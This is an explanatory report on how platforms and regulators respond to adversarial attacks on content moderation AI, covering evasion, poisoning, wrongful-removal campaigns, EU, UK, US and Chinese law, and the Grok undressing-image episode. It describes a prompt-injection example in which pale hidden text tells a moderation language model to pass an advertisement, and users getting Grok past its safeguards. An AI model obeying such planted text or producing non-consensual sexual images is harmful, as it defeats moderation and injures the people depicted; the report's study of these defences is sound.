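# Governance responses to adversarial attacks on AI systems used by social media platforms and regulators

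## Automated moderation, attacks on it, and how they became a governance issue

Automated moderation uses software to detect, rank, restrict or remove users' posts without a person deciding each case. Large social media platforms depend on it because people upload far more than any staff could review. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a policy report from Harvard's Belfer Center, puts the number of images shared online at over three billion a day. It also reports that Facebook removed 21 million pieces of lewd content in the first quarter of 2018, and that algorithms had flagged 96% of them.

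Some users try to fool this software with adversarial attacks, which are deliberate attempts to make an AI system give a wrong result. On a social media platform, that usually means a forbidden post stays up or a permitted post comes down. Engineers respond by hardening the model, for example by training it again on altered posts that fooled it. This helps up to a point, but Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) argue in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that no one should expect a complex model to resist every attack, because nobody can foresee every kind and attackers adapt to each defence. Some attacks will therefore get through. Governance concerns what people do about them: how a platform tests its system and checks its decisions, whom it warns, and what a regulator can demand to see.

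### One post through the pipeline

When a user uploads a photograph, one of the first checks is often hash matching, though platforms differ in which checks they run and in what order. The software computes a compact fingerprint of the photograph and compares it with fingerprints of known forbidden material. Smaller sites can use an existing service, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA. A match is strong evidence because someone has already judged the original picture. Hash matching can't identify new forbidden pictures because their fingerprints aren't on the list.

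If nothing matches, the post goes to a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score how likely an item is to break a rule. A well-documented case is Perspective, a tool from Google and its sister company Jigsaw that scores comments for "toxicity". According to *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017), its developers collected millions of comments, asked panels of ten people to rate them, and used the ratings as training examples.

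The platform sets a threshold for the classifier's score, and a post that scores above it is removed, shown to fewer people or queued for review. In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 posts, 100 break the rules. At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier might catch 70 of the 100 and wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 permitted posts. Its recall, the share of violating posts it catches, would be 70%, and its false positive rate, the share of permitted posts it wrongly flags, would be 1%. At a threshold of 0.5, it might catch 90 violating posts and wrongly flag 495 permitted ones. That would raise recall to 90% and the false positive rate to 5%, and more than five in six flagged posts would be permitted ones. The platform has to decide whether it is worse to miss violating posts or to flag permitted ones, and the answer may differ between child abuse images and rude jokes.

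Posts with middling scores may go on to a large language model, which takes the post and the platform's written policy together as input and returns a judgement. Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026), in *Bending the Rules*, call these models a "linchpin" of automated moderation. They also point out that Facebook's written policy on hate speech became increasingly rule-like over the years, at least until 2025, while the models that enforce it behave flexibly and rather unpredictably, as if they applied millions of tiny unwritten rules.

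Hard cases go to a person. In 2017, for example, the New York Times planned to use Perspective software to flag abusive comments for its human moderators. Other users may also report a post, which can send it back for another check or, if enough reports arrive, trigger an automatic restriction. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would rely more on user reports and less on its own searches for violations. If the platform takes a post down, its author can appeal to have a person or a second system review it.

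The outcome of a review or an appeal can become a training label for the next version of the classifier, so the training data depends partly on what users say, which can be deliberately false.

### Letting bad content through, taking good content down

If a gardening forum forbids advertisements for fertiliser, a seller might write "fert1liser" to get past its word filter. This is evasion, which means altering forbidden content so that the system lets it pass. Changing a banned picture until its fingerprint no longer matches the forum's list is also evasion. Testers usually measure evasion by the attack success rate, the share of items first flagged as unsafe that pass as safe once altered. If the filter flagged 50 advertisements and 20 of them pass after alteration, the rate is 40%. This rate excludes advertisements that the filter missed from the start, so a filter with very poor recall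 can still have a low attack success rate, and the two figures should be reported together.

Moderators cannot infer a person's motive from the evasion technique alone, because some people evade filters for good reasons. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) describes how political activists in China get past keyword filters on Weibo by replacing censored keywords with words that sound the same. Comiter also acknowledges that attacks on AI can protect people from an oppressive government.

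Prompt injection, a newer way to achieve the same end, hides instructions in content so that a language model processing it follows them. The fertiliser seller might add a line in text too pale for people to notice, instructing the forum's language model to class the post as gardening advice. An ordinary classifier doesn't follow instructions, so it would only score the extra words.

Poisoning, which works more slowly, corrupts the data, reports or ratings from which a system learns. If the seller's friends spend a month marking fertiliser advertisements as acceptable, the next version of the filter may let all such advertisements through, including those from sellers who had no part in the scheme. Hosseini and colleagues noted that Perspective might be vulnerable to poisoning because its public web page invited visitors to correct its scores, but they did not test this.

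All the examples so far leave forbidden content up. A wrongful-removal attack makes the system remove or restrict permitted content or an innocent account. On the gardening forum, a group might report a rival's photographs of roses until an automatic restriction sets in. Poisoning can also cause wrongful removals, and in 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed how few messages it takes to poison SpamBayes, an email filter that learned from its users' mail which words are typical of spam. The researchers sent it messages full of ordinary English words. The filter's owner would correctly file these as spam, and the filter would then learn that ordinary words indicate spam. Once such messages made up 1% of a training set of 10,000, the filter misjudged so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from keeping it on.

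A narrower version of the attack targeted a single expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. When the attacker could guess 30% of the words in the email, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the emails tested, though there were only 20. The 1% figure slightly overstates the bulk attack's efficiency, because the attack messages were enormous. In one version, attack messages making up 2% of the training set contained over six times as many words as all the other mail combined. Nelson and colleagues then tried a defence that measured each message's effect on the filter before learning from it. In a small trial, it caught every bulk attack message but could not pick out the narrowly aimed ones.

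*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that attacks that block legitimate material are quite rare in the research literature. This is poor evidence that they are rare on social media, where an attacker can file a false report with a click. It does mean that a platform will find more published advice on evasion than on wrongful removal. The obvious response to evasion is to lower the filter's threshold so that it catches altered posts, but this can make wrongful removal worse, because it puts more permitted posts at risk and makes it easier for an attacker to get one removed.

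### From spam filters to toxicity scores

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, dates research on adversarial attacks from work on spam in 2004. Many other accounts date it from 2014, when attacks on image recognition became widely known. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described a cycle that moderators would recognise today. Spam filters worked well at first. Then spammers learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation, engineers rebuilt the filters by hand, and the spammers found new tricks.

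Dalvi and colleagues wrote this down as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The filter they studied gives each feature of a message, such as a word, a weight that depends on how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail. Leaving aside a constant for how common spam is overall, the score is the sum of the weights:

score = Σ log [ P(feature | spam) / P(feature | legitimate) ]

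A message counts as spam if its score exceeds the threshold, so the spammer has to lower the score by at least the excess. Each change lowers it by some amount but has a cost, if only because a garbled advertisement sells less. The spammer's best plan is the set of changes that lowers the score enough at the lowest total cost, and it is worth carrying out only if that cost is smaller than the gain from getting through. In the experiments, a filter built to anticipate this plan could greatly outperform an ordinary one. The theory assumes that each side knows the other's costs, which Dalvi and colleagues concede is unlikely in practice.

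Under the model, a defender who cannot improve the classifier can still stop the spammer by raising the cost of each attempt or reducing the gain from success. Much of what platforms and regulators can do falls into these two categories.

In 2005 spammers moved their text into pictures, where text filters could not read it. Defenders answered with fingerprints of known spam images, an early relative of today's hash matching, and with software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the pictures. Biggio and Roli conclude that a designer who waits for each new trick will always be behind, and should simulate attacks before releasing a system. Security professionals call this red teaming, in which people or software attack a system with permission.

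Attacks on images made the subject famous. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a neural network mislabel it. They found one for every picture they tried, usually too faint for a person to see, and called the altered pictures "adversarial examples". In one set of altered photographs, the network labelled every picture an ostrich. Random noise was much less effective at fooling the network, which still correctly labelled 51% of handwritten digits that were so noisy people could hardly read them. It mislabelled every digit altered to fool it, even though those changes were far smaller.

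Szegedy and colleagues also tested the altered digits on networks other than the one each was designed to fool. These networks misclassified between 2% and 87% of the digits, depending on the pair. Keeping a classifier secret therefore protects a platform only partly, since an attacker can develop attacks on a different one.

Toxicity classifiers were the next target. On 24 February 2017, soon after Perspective's launch, Hosseini and colleagues took nine insulting sentences from the tool's demonstration page and slightly changed the spelling, punctuation or spacing of the offensive words. The scores fell from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%. The researchers needed only the public page, not access to the model. The tool also made the opposite mistake. When they put "not" in front of the insults, the scores mostly stayed high, between 65% and 84%. One of their proposed defences, which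 required no change to the model, was to temporarily block any user who kept failing the filter, since an attacker has to try several versions before one works.

A year later, *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) tested six kinds of automated alteration on seven hate speech classifiers from the research literature. Most of the alterations seriously weakened all seven. The most damaging one removed the spaces between words and added a single friendly word. It lowered the F1 score, a measure that combines recall with the share of flagged items that really are violations, to 0.01 or below for the five classifiers that work on whole words. The two that work on individual characters fell less, from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. Training on altered examples repaired much of the damage from the other attacks, but it did almost nothing for the word-based classifiers when the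 spaces were removed.

In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues also retested Perspective on the nine altered sentences from 2017. The sentences now scored between 0.38 and 0.94, so Google had evidently improved it. Their combined attack then brought all nine below 0.40, the level under which Perspective labelled a comment "unlikely to be considered toxic". *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) finds no significant improvement since 2017. The two findings are compatible because the 2018 retest used misspellings and the 2026 paper concentrates on negation, such as "not an idiot", and Google could have improved Perspective's handling of one without the other.

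### How the subject reached policy

Policy papers began to discuss this research in 2019, many of them focusing on the military and national security. That February, the US Department of Defense promised to fund work on AI more resilient to "hacking and adversarial spoofing", as OODA Loop's *What the Pentagon's new AI strategy means for cybersecurity* (2019) reported. In October, Herpig's *Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2019) called on governments to include the security of machine learning in their national AI strategies. Of these, only Comiter's report, published in August, addresses social media. It lists content filters first among five areas exposed to attack, before the military and law enforcement. It proposes a compliance programme in which organisations would weigh the risk of attack before deploying a system, make attacks harder to carry out and plan their response. Regulators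 would make the programme compulsory for government and for other high-risk uses.

In the EU, the idea first appeared in the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI presented them on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft, according to a notice from TALP (2019), a language technology centre in Barcelona. One of the requirements was "technical robustness and safety". PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on research ethics and data protection, lists its four parts: resilience to attack and security, a fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability and reproducibility. The requirement thus covered attacks alongside accidents and inaccuracy.

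Nolte and colleagues write that the Commission's 2020 White Paper on Artificial Intelligence still put resilience to attack under "robustness and accuracy", and that the draft AI Act of 2021 was the first official document to separate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with attacks moved to cybersecurity. ENCAVIBS, a research project at the University of Luxembourg, notes that the draft expressly covered data poisoning and adversarial attacks on trained models.

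Under the new division, robustness covers unintended errors and cybersecurity covers deliberate interference. The final Act kept this division and calls for "technical and organisational measures" only under robustness, while its paragraph on cybersecurity refers to technical solutions. Human reviewers, appeals and response plans are organisational measures, so the cybersecurity wording leaves out much of what a moderation team would do about an attack.

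The draft's requirement also applied only to systems it classed as high-risk. It put spam filters in the lowest class, minimal risk, where it did not intervene at all, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission proposes first ever legal framework to regulate AI*. The draft classed systems by the harm they could do, so seventeen years of attacks on spam filters did not affect their classification.

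### Why it came to matter more

While lawyers were drafting rules, platforms were automating more of their moderation. Keydar and colleagues give several reasons, including the spread of hate speech, the cost of moderation and public anger over human moderators' working conditions. The COVID-19 pandemic then kept many moderators away from their workplaces just as misinformation surged. In April 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the new automation must be temporary. Six years later, two of its staff, York and McSherry (2026), had given up on its being temporary, as their title, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, shows.

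Laws came to depend on the same software. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and the UK's Online Safety Act give platforms duties concerning illegal content, and a platform handling billions of items a day can hardly meet them without automation. How well the duties work therefore depends on how well the filters work. Users had already shown how unreliable those filters can be in March 2019, when they re-uploaded altered copies of the Christchurch attacker's video.

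Comiter argues that content slipping past a filter is easier to miss than a stolen database or a crashed server, because it sets off no alarm. Ordinary accuracy figures may not reveal the problem either. Biggio and Roli describe two hypothetical classifiers, one of which makes fewer mistakes on normal data but performs worse than the other once attacks grow strong enough. A platform or regulator that compared them on everyday traffic would choose the one more vulnerable to strong attacks.

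Adversarial attacks concern regulators both as supervisors of platforms and as users of AI. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission oversees very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, under the DSA. Regulators also run AI tools, for instance to search for illegal content or sort complaints. Comiter wanted security requirements for government systems as well as private ones, and the case is just as strong for regulators' tools. Anyone able to file complaints could submit large numbers of false ones, and a tool that learns from past complaints would learn from those too.

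## What the law requires of platforms

The EU's AI Act names several kinds of attack, but only in its rules for high-risk systems, which don't cover ordinary content moderation. The Digital Services Act does govern moderation, but refers more loosely to "manipulation". British and American laws barely mention attackers and instead require platforms to keep certain material off their services or remove it quickly. Compliance staff therefore have to work out which general duty covers each kind of attack.

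### Duties that most platforms share

A service's duties under the DSA depend on what it does and how large it is. The lightest duties apply to all intermediary services, from internet access providers to social networks. Further duties apply to online platforms, which store what users post and show it to the public. Small companies, with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million, are exempt from most of these further duties. The heaviest duties apply only to very large online platforms and very large search engines.

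A few duties relevant to attacks also apply below that top level. In the adopted text published by the Council of the EU, Article 15 requires services to report on their moderation at least once a year, including indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. Small companies are exempt here too. The article doesn't require a separate figure for content altered to fool the tools, so a platform can comply with numbers drawn from everyday traffic.

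Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain about a moderation decision, free of charge. Platforms must have qualified staff supervise decisions on these complaints and cannot leave them to software alone. This process is the main way for users to recover accounts they lost in a wrongful-removal attack.

Article 23 comes closest to a rule against the attackers themselves. After a warning, a platform must suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content and stop processing reports from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones. Before doing either, it must consider the number of illegal posts or unfounded reports, their share of the person's total, their seriousness and, where it can tell, the person's intent. The rule works better against a persistent individual than a group, because an organiser who spreads false reports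 over fifty accounts may never file "frequently" from any one of them.

None of these duties requires a platform to catch altered content, and the DSA bars authorities from imposing a general duty to monitor what users post. If the gardening forum's filter misses a disguised advertisement for a banned pesticide, that failure alone doesn't breach the DSA, but the forum must deal diligently with any report about the advertisement.

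### Very large platforms must assess manipulation

Under Article 34, a very large platform must assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year. It must also do so before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The article groups the risks under four headings:

- illegal content
- fundamental rights
- elections, public debate and public security
- gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's well-being

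For each risk, the platform has to consider how its own systems contribute, including its content moderation.

Article 34(2) also requires the assessment to analyse whether and how the risks are affected by "intentional manipulation" of the service, "including by inauthentic use or automated exploitation". The DSA doesn't define manipulation, but its recitals (non-binding introductory paragraphs that explain the law) give fake accounts, bots and deceptive use as examples. These examples fit an organised campaign better than a lone seller who misspells the name of a banned pesticide.

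A platform would still find it hard to leave the lone seller out of its risk assessment. If disguised advertisements get past the filter, illegal content spreads, and the platform has to assess how its moderation system affects that risk, whether or not it calls the seller's trick manipulation. Facebook does call this kind of evasion manipulation. Its 2025 risk assessment describes "intentional manipulation by threat actors to persistently adapt to evade detection" in the spread of child sexual abuse material, and also mentions coded hashtags and blocked users who return with new accounts.

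The quotation appears in the second annual report on systemic risks by the European Board for Digital Services (2026), where national regulators and the Commission coordinate their work on the DSA. The Board's own categories are less clear-cut. It lists mass reporting campaigns under manipulation, but it lists sellers who relist illegal goods after superficial changes under content moderation.

The DSA addresses wrongful-removal attacks more explicitly. One recital names abusive notices, meaning reports filed to silence someone or hamper a competitor, as a possible risk to fundamental rights. The law doesn't mention poisoning or prompt injection by name. It can fairly easily be read to cover poisoning, since platforms must also consider their own data practices, and a classifier that learns from false reports is a problem of both data and manipulation. Prompt injection was little known when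 lawmakers finished the DSA in 2022, but planting text to mislead a platform's language model is manipulation of the service on any ordinary reading.

The Commission has already used this part of the law. On 17 December 2024, shortly after the first round of Romania's presidential election, it opened formal proceedings against TikTok over election risks. According to the announcement, reproduced in the textbook chapter *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections*, the proceedings covered subjects including coordinated manipulation and "automated exploitation" in connection with TikTok's recommender systems. The case concerns what the software promotes rather than what it removes, but Article 34(2) covers both.

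A platform can break the law simply by assessing its risks poorly. On 28 May 2026 the Commission adopted its first non-compliance decision under the risk assessment rules, against the online marketplace Temu. It found that Temu had failed to diligently identify, analyse and assess the risk of illegal products on its site. The same reasoning would apply to a platform that knew people were evading its filters and left this out of its assessment, although the Temu decision was not based on adversarial attacks. Fines under the DSA can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

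Platforms must also keep the documents behind each assessment for at least three years and hand them over on request. According to a recital, these include data on the testing of algorithms. A platform that attacks its own filter, finds a weakness and does not fix it may therefore hold evidence against itself. This gives platforms a good reason to fix the weaknesses they find, but perhaps also a reason to test less thoroughly.

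### Mitigation has to work, but the DSA doesn't prescribe how

Once a very large platform has identified its risks, Article 35 requires it to adopt mitigation measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and tailored to those risks. The article lists eleven kinds of measure, and several are well suited to countering attacks. A platform can change its moderation processes and assign more people to them. It can also test and adapt its algorithms, strengthen internal testing and documentation, or cooperate with other platforms through codes of conduct and crisis protocols.

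The DSA's list of mitigation measures opens with the words "may include, where applicable", so no clause in the DSA orders a platform to carry out red teaming or any other particular test. But the measures must be "effective", and a platform that has never tested its classifier on altered content will find it hard to show that the classifier is effective against people who alter content.

Article 35 also limits how a platform may respond, by requiring it to pay particular attention to how its measures affect fundamental rights. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 caught 20 more violating posts but wrongly flagged 396 more permitted ones. If the violations were minor insults, that change would be hard to defend as proportionate. Measures aimed at the attacker, such as limits on how often a new account can post, may restrict much less speech.

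Under the DSA's recitals, proportionality also depends on the company's economic capacity. A very large platform with modest income, such as Wikipedia, can reasonably do less than Facebook. The DSA sets no minimum recall or maximum attack success rate, and it doesn't specify how often a platform should test.

### What the Board found in July 2026

The DSA provides a way to fill in the detail. Each year the Board, in cooperation with the Commission, must publish a report that includes best practices for mitigating systemic risks. The first report, published on 18 November 2025, named no best practices. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, criticised the report for omitting this required content.

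The second report, dated 1 July 2026, names none either. It covers the year to 16 February 2026 and draws on published risk assessments from 23 very large platforms and two search engines, along with audits and evidence from researchers and civil society groups. The European Board for Digital Services says it will identify best practices in later editions because the DSA is still at an early stage, and that nothing in the report is guidance on how to comply.

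The report lists the measures companies say they take. Most say they combine automated and human moderation. At some, software flags suspicious items at scale and passes those that need finer judgement to trained reviewers. Some monitor performance and test their models to check quality, and some share data with other platforms to detect coordinated fake activity. Some use AI red teaming to simulate attackers.

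The red teaming entry appears among measures on deepfakes, chatbots and labels for AI-generated content, and the Board doesn't specify which systems the companies attacked. The companies may have tested their image generators but not the classifiers used to decide what stays up.

Some companies also train the classifier on their reviewers' decisions, but the report has no information on whether they guard against attackers who deceive the reviewers.

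Civil society groups also suggested comparing moderation results with a "gold standard" set of examples labelled by experts, and using better software for reading text inside images to catch hate speech. The second suggestion was still being made in 2026, although spammers were hiding text in images in 2005.

The Board rightly warns that a measure in the catalogue may be common because it is cheap or easy to run, and that a company may mention a measure without applying it in a way that reduces any risk. But after two reports, this caution still leaves platforms, auditors and regulators without an official benchmark for how much testing against evasion is enough.

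### The AI Act is more precise about attacks

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. As in the draft, robustness concerns accidental faults and cybersecurity concerns deliberate attacks, which the Act describes as attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's vulnerabilities.

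The paragraph on cybersecurity is more specific than any provision of the DSA. It lists poisoning of the training data or of a pre-trained component, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws". Where appropriate, providers must have technical solutions to prevent, detect, respond to and control such attacks.

The distinction between accident and attack is awkward for moderation. Suppose two members of a gardening forum write "fert1liser", one by mistake and the other to get an advertisement past the filter. The filter makes the same error in both cases, and engineers would fix both with the same change, yet the first falls under robustness and the second under cybersecurity.

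Nolte and colleagues find several problems with this division. It conflicts with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines cybersecurity to cover both accidental and deliberate threats. A system certified under the 2019 act can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, even though the certificate and the requirement are based on different definitions.

The two halves also set different standards. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to accidental faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that this is because a provider has more control over its own errors than over what attackers do. That is a fair reason for a system that sorts university applications, where attacks are presumably rare, but it makes less sense for a spam filter, which exists to deal with people who try to get past it.

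The cybersecurity paragraph omits organisational measures, which is unusual because the EU's data protection law and its directive on network security require both technical and organisational measures. Nolte and colleagues think the omission matters less than it might, because an organisation that uses a high-risk system must take both kinds of measure to follow the provider's instructions, which include the cybersecurity measures.

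Another weakness in the law is that the AI Act lets providers choose the accuracy metric. Researchers usually measure robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on ordinary data with its accuracy on altered data, and a smaller gap means a more robust model. Nolte and colleagues point out that a model may look more robust under one metric than under another.

In the batch of 10,000 posts, at the threshold of 0.8, the classifier caught 70 of 100 violating posts and correctly passed 9,801 permitted ones, so it judged 98.7% of all posts correctly. If attackers then disguised their posts and it caught only 35, recall would halve from 70% to 35%, but the share of correct judgements would fall only to 98.4%. A provider that reported only the share of correct judgements could describe its classifier as very robust.

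Nolte and colleagues also propose a test for which vulnerabilities are specific to AI, a term the Act uses without defining it. A vulnerability passes if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with fixed rules written by people. By this test, the faint changes that made a neural network label pictures of other things as ostriches are specific to AI, while "fert1liser" is not, because it would also get past a simple list of banned words. The misspelling would still count as an attack on a system vulnerability, so the general duty of resilience would cover it, but the list of AI-specific attacks might not.

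Article 15 refers to attacks by "unauthorised" third parties, which seems to include users who upload doctored pictures from their own accounts. A provider might argue that the rule excludes these users because account holders are authorised to post. However, the Act expressly covers inputs designed to mislead a model, and on a social network attackers submit these through the same upload button as everyone else.

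### Ordinary moderation is not high-risk

These requirements apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU safety laws, such as those on toys and medical devices. It is also high-risk if it is intended for a sensitive use listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

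The annex does not list content moderation. The closest entry covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. A filter that removes false claims about polling stations affects what voters read, but its purpose is to enforce the platform's rules. The entry probably does not cover such a filter unless the provider designed it to sway voters.

The drafting history supports the same conclusion. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding to Annex III the recommender systems that very large social media platforms use to choose what users see, but the final Act left them out. It is therefore difficult to argue that lawmakers implicitly included the software that removes posts.

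A platform may still run high-risk systems alongside its moderation. For example, software that targets job advertisements at particular users falls under the employment heading, and some software that sorts people by sensitive traits inferred from their faces falls under biometrics. A company that builds such tools for its own use must ensure they meet Article 15. It can apply the same tests to its moderation, but the AI Act does not require it to.

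Platforms that moderate with a large language model get some indirect help from the AI Act. Since August 2025, it has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and protect the models against attack. The makers test for dangers that their models could pose to society at large, and have no particular reason to check whether a line of pale text can make a model approve an advertisement on a gardening forum. A platform that wants to know this has to test its own system, with its own policy in the prompt.

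### A delay, and a new ban that names circumvention

Even providers of high-risk systems have more time to comply. The requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. They now apply from 2 December 2027, and the requirements for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

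The regulation's recitals blame late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. The standards are supposed to turn phrases like "appropriate level" into something an engineer can test, and a system that conforms to them is presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

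The same regulation also added a ban that addresses evasion more directly than anything else in EU platform law. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited certain AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material because the provider hasn't put reasonable safeguards in place.

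According to the recital on the ban, providers have to correct misuse that they observe or that others report, "including circumvention" of their safeguards. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently less likely. When judging whether their safeguards meet this standard, providers have to account for foreseeable circumvention that needs no "significant technical modification". A provider should therefore expect people to reword a refused request, but probably need not defend against someone who retrains an openly released model.

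This ban concerns systems that create pictures, so it applies to a social network that offers its users an image generator but not to a filter that only checks uploads. Such a company now has an explicit duty to keep up with people who get around the generator's safeguards, while its duty to do the same for its upload filter rests on the general wording of the DSA.

### The United Kingdom

The Online Safety Act 2023 applies to services on which users can encounter each other's content, including small ones. Providers must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering the most serious kinds, which the Act calls priority illegal content. They must also minimise how long such content stays up, and remove any illegal content swiftly once they know about it. These duties don't mention attempts to fool a filter, but a provider whose measures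 fail when someone crops a picture would have trouble arguing that they were proportionate.

Ofcom's codes of practice recommend measures for meeting the duties. A provider that adopts these measures counts as complying with the relevant duty. It may choose other measures, but must record what it did and why this meets the duty. The British system is therefore more definite than the DSA, where nobody has yet identified a measure that is sufficient.

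The codes recommend hash matching to detect known child sexual abuse material on certain higher-risk services, including large social networks and file-sharing services. They specify perceptual hash matching, which gives similar pictures similar fingerprints. An image can therefore still match after a change of colour or a small crop, although a larger alteration can prevent a match. In autumn 2026, the recommendation was extended to intimate images shared without consent.

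Under the codes, a provider should also configure the software to strike a suitable balance between missed and mistaken matches, and people should review a proportion of the matches. The provider should use fingerprint lists that are secure against interference. This protects against poisoning, since anyone who could add an innocent picture's fingerprint to a list could have every copy of the picture removed. These measures address several kinds of adversarial attack, although Ofcom doesn't describe them in those terms.

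A recommended measure can also limit what providers do. A provider that has installed hash matching as the code describes has met that part of its duty, so it has little legal reason to go further when attackers learn to defeat it. Protection against new attacks then depends largely on how quickly Ofcom updates the codes.

### The United States and China

American federal law imposes no general duty to moderate content, but the Take It Down Act of 2025 creates a narrow one for intimate images published without the subject's consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, websites and apps that mainly host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission enforces these rules.

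The word "identical" makes the duty easy to evade. Trimming a few pixels from the edge of a picture makes a copy that is no longer identical, so the Act doesn't require the platform to look for it. The victim can send another request, which starts another 48-hour period, but the person who posted the picture can then trim it again. A platform can break this cycle by also using perceptual hash matching to look for near copies, though the Act doesn't require this.

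The short deadline also makes wrongful-removal attacks easier. A platform that delays acting on a doubtful request risks enforcement, while the Act protects one that removes a lawful picture in good faith. The Act has no equivalent of the DSA's rule on people who repeatedly file unfounded reports.

China takes a different approach to one kind of evasion by regulating the attacker directly. Its rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, forbid any organisation or individual to maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide the required labels. They also forbid supplying tools or services for this purpose. Platforms must check for labels as well. In terms of Dalvi and colleagues' spam model, such a rule makes an attack less worthwhile without any change to the classifier, provided that the authorities can find the attacker.

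### The duties side by side

The table sets out the main duties and how directly each one refers to attacks.

| Duty | Who must comply | Are attacks named? |
|---|---|---|
| DSA Article 15: report yearly on moderation, with accuracy indicators | Intermediary services, except small companies | No |
| DSA Article 20: offer appeals that qualified staff supervise | Online platforms, except small companies | Implied, as a remedy for wrongful removal |
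| DSA Article 23: suspend repeat posters of illegal content and stop processing repeated unfounded reports | Online platforms, except small companies | Partly: unfounded reports |
| DSA Article 34: assess systemic risks | Very large online platforms and search engines | Yes, broadly: "intentional manipulation" |
| DSA Article 35: mitigate those risks | Very large online platforms and search engines | Implied; testing is an option |
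| AI Act Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Annex III systems from 2 December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems, which ordinary moderation is not | Yes, by type |
| AI Act ban on systems that produce child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images (since 2 December 2026) | Providers and users of AI systems that generate or manipulate such material | Yes: a recital names circumvention |
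| Online Safety Act: prevent and remove illegal content | Services with user content; hash matching only for some | Implied |
| Take It Down Act: remove intimate images within 48 hours, with known identical copies | Websites and apps that mainly host users' content | No; altered copies fall outside the duty |
| China's labelling rules: do not remove or forge AI labels | Any organisation or individual | Yes, for labels |

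## Who is responsible when users get past the system

A platform accused of failing to stop harmful content can answer that its safeguards were sound and determined users defeated them. This will sometimes be true, since no complex model resists every attack, so regulators and courts have to decide how much resistance they can fairly expect. They have faced this question over the sexualised images that the AI model Grok produced on X, and over the face scans that websites use to keep children away from pornography.

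### What happened with Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok, which people can use in an app, on a website or inside X. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), from a case discussed below, gives a timeline. Around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit pictures posted on the platform. Many users asked it to undress the people pictured. xAI tightened its filters against sexualised images of children around 4 January and limited image generation to paying users around 9 January. On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. Two days later, the Guardian reported that it could still turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis, and post the videos on X.

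Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed the images that the Grok account posted to X over 24 hours in early January. About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or "nudifying", according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit organisation, estimated from a sample that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, or roughly 11,400 an hour. It estimated that about 23,000 of these images appeared to depict children. The two rates cover different periods, so they needn't agree, and both counts use categories broader than illegal images.

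In a study based on 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January, the research group AI Forensics found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those showed people who presented as women, Computer Weekly reported. The study gives no total for such images, but it suggests that they were a large part of what people were using Grok for on X.

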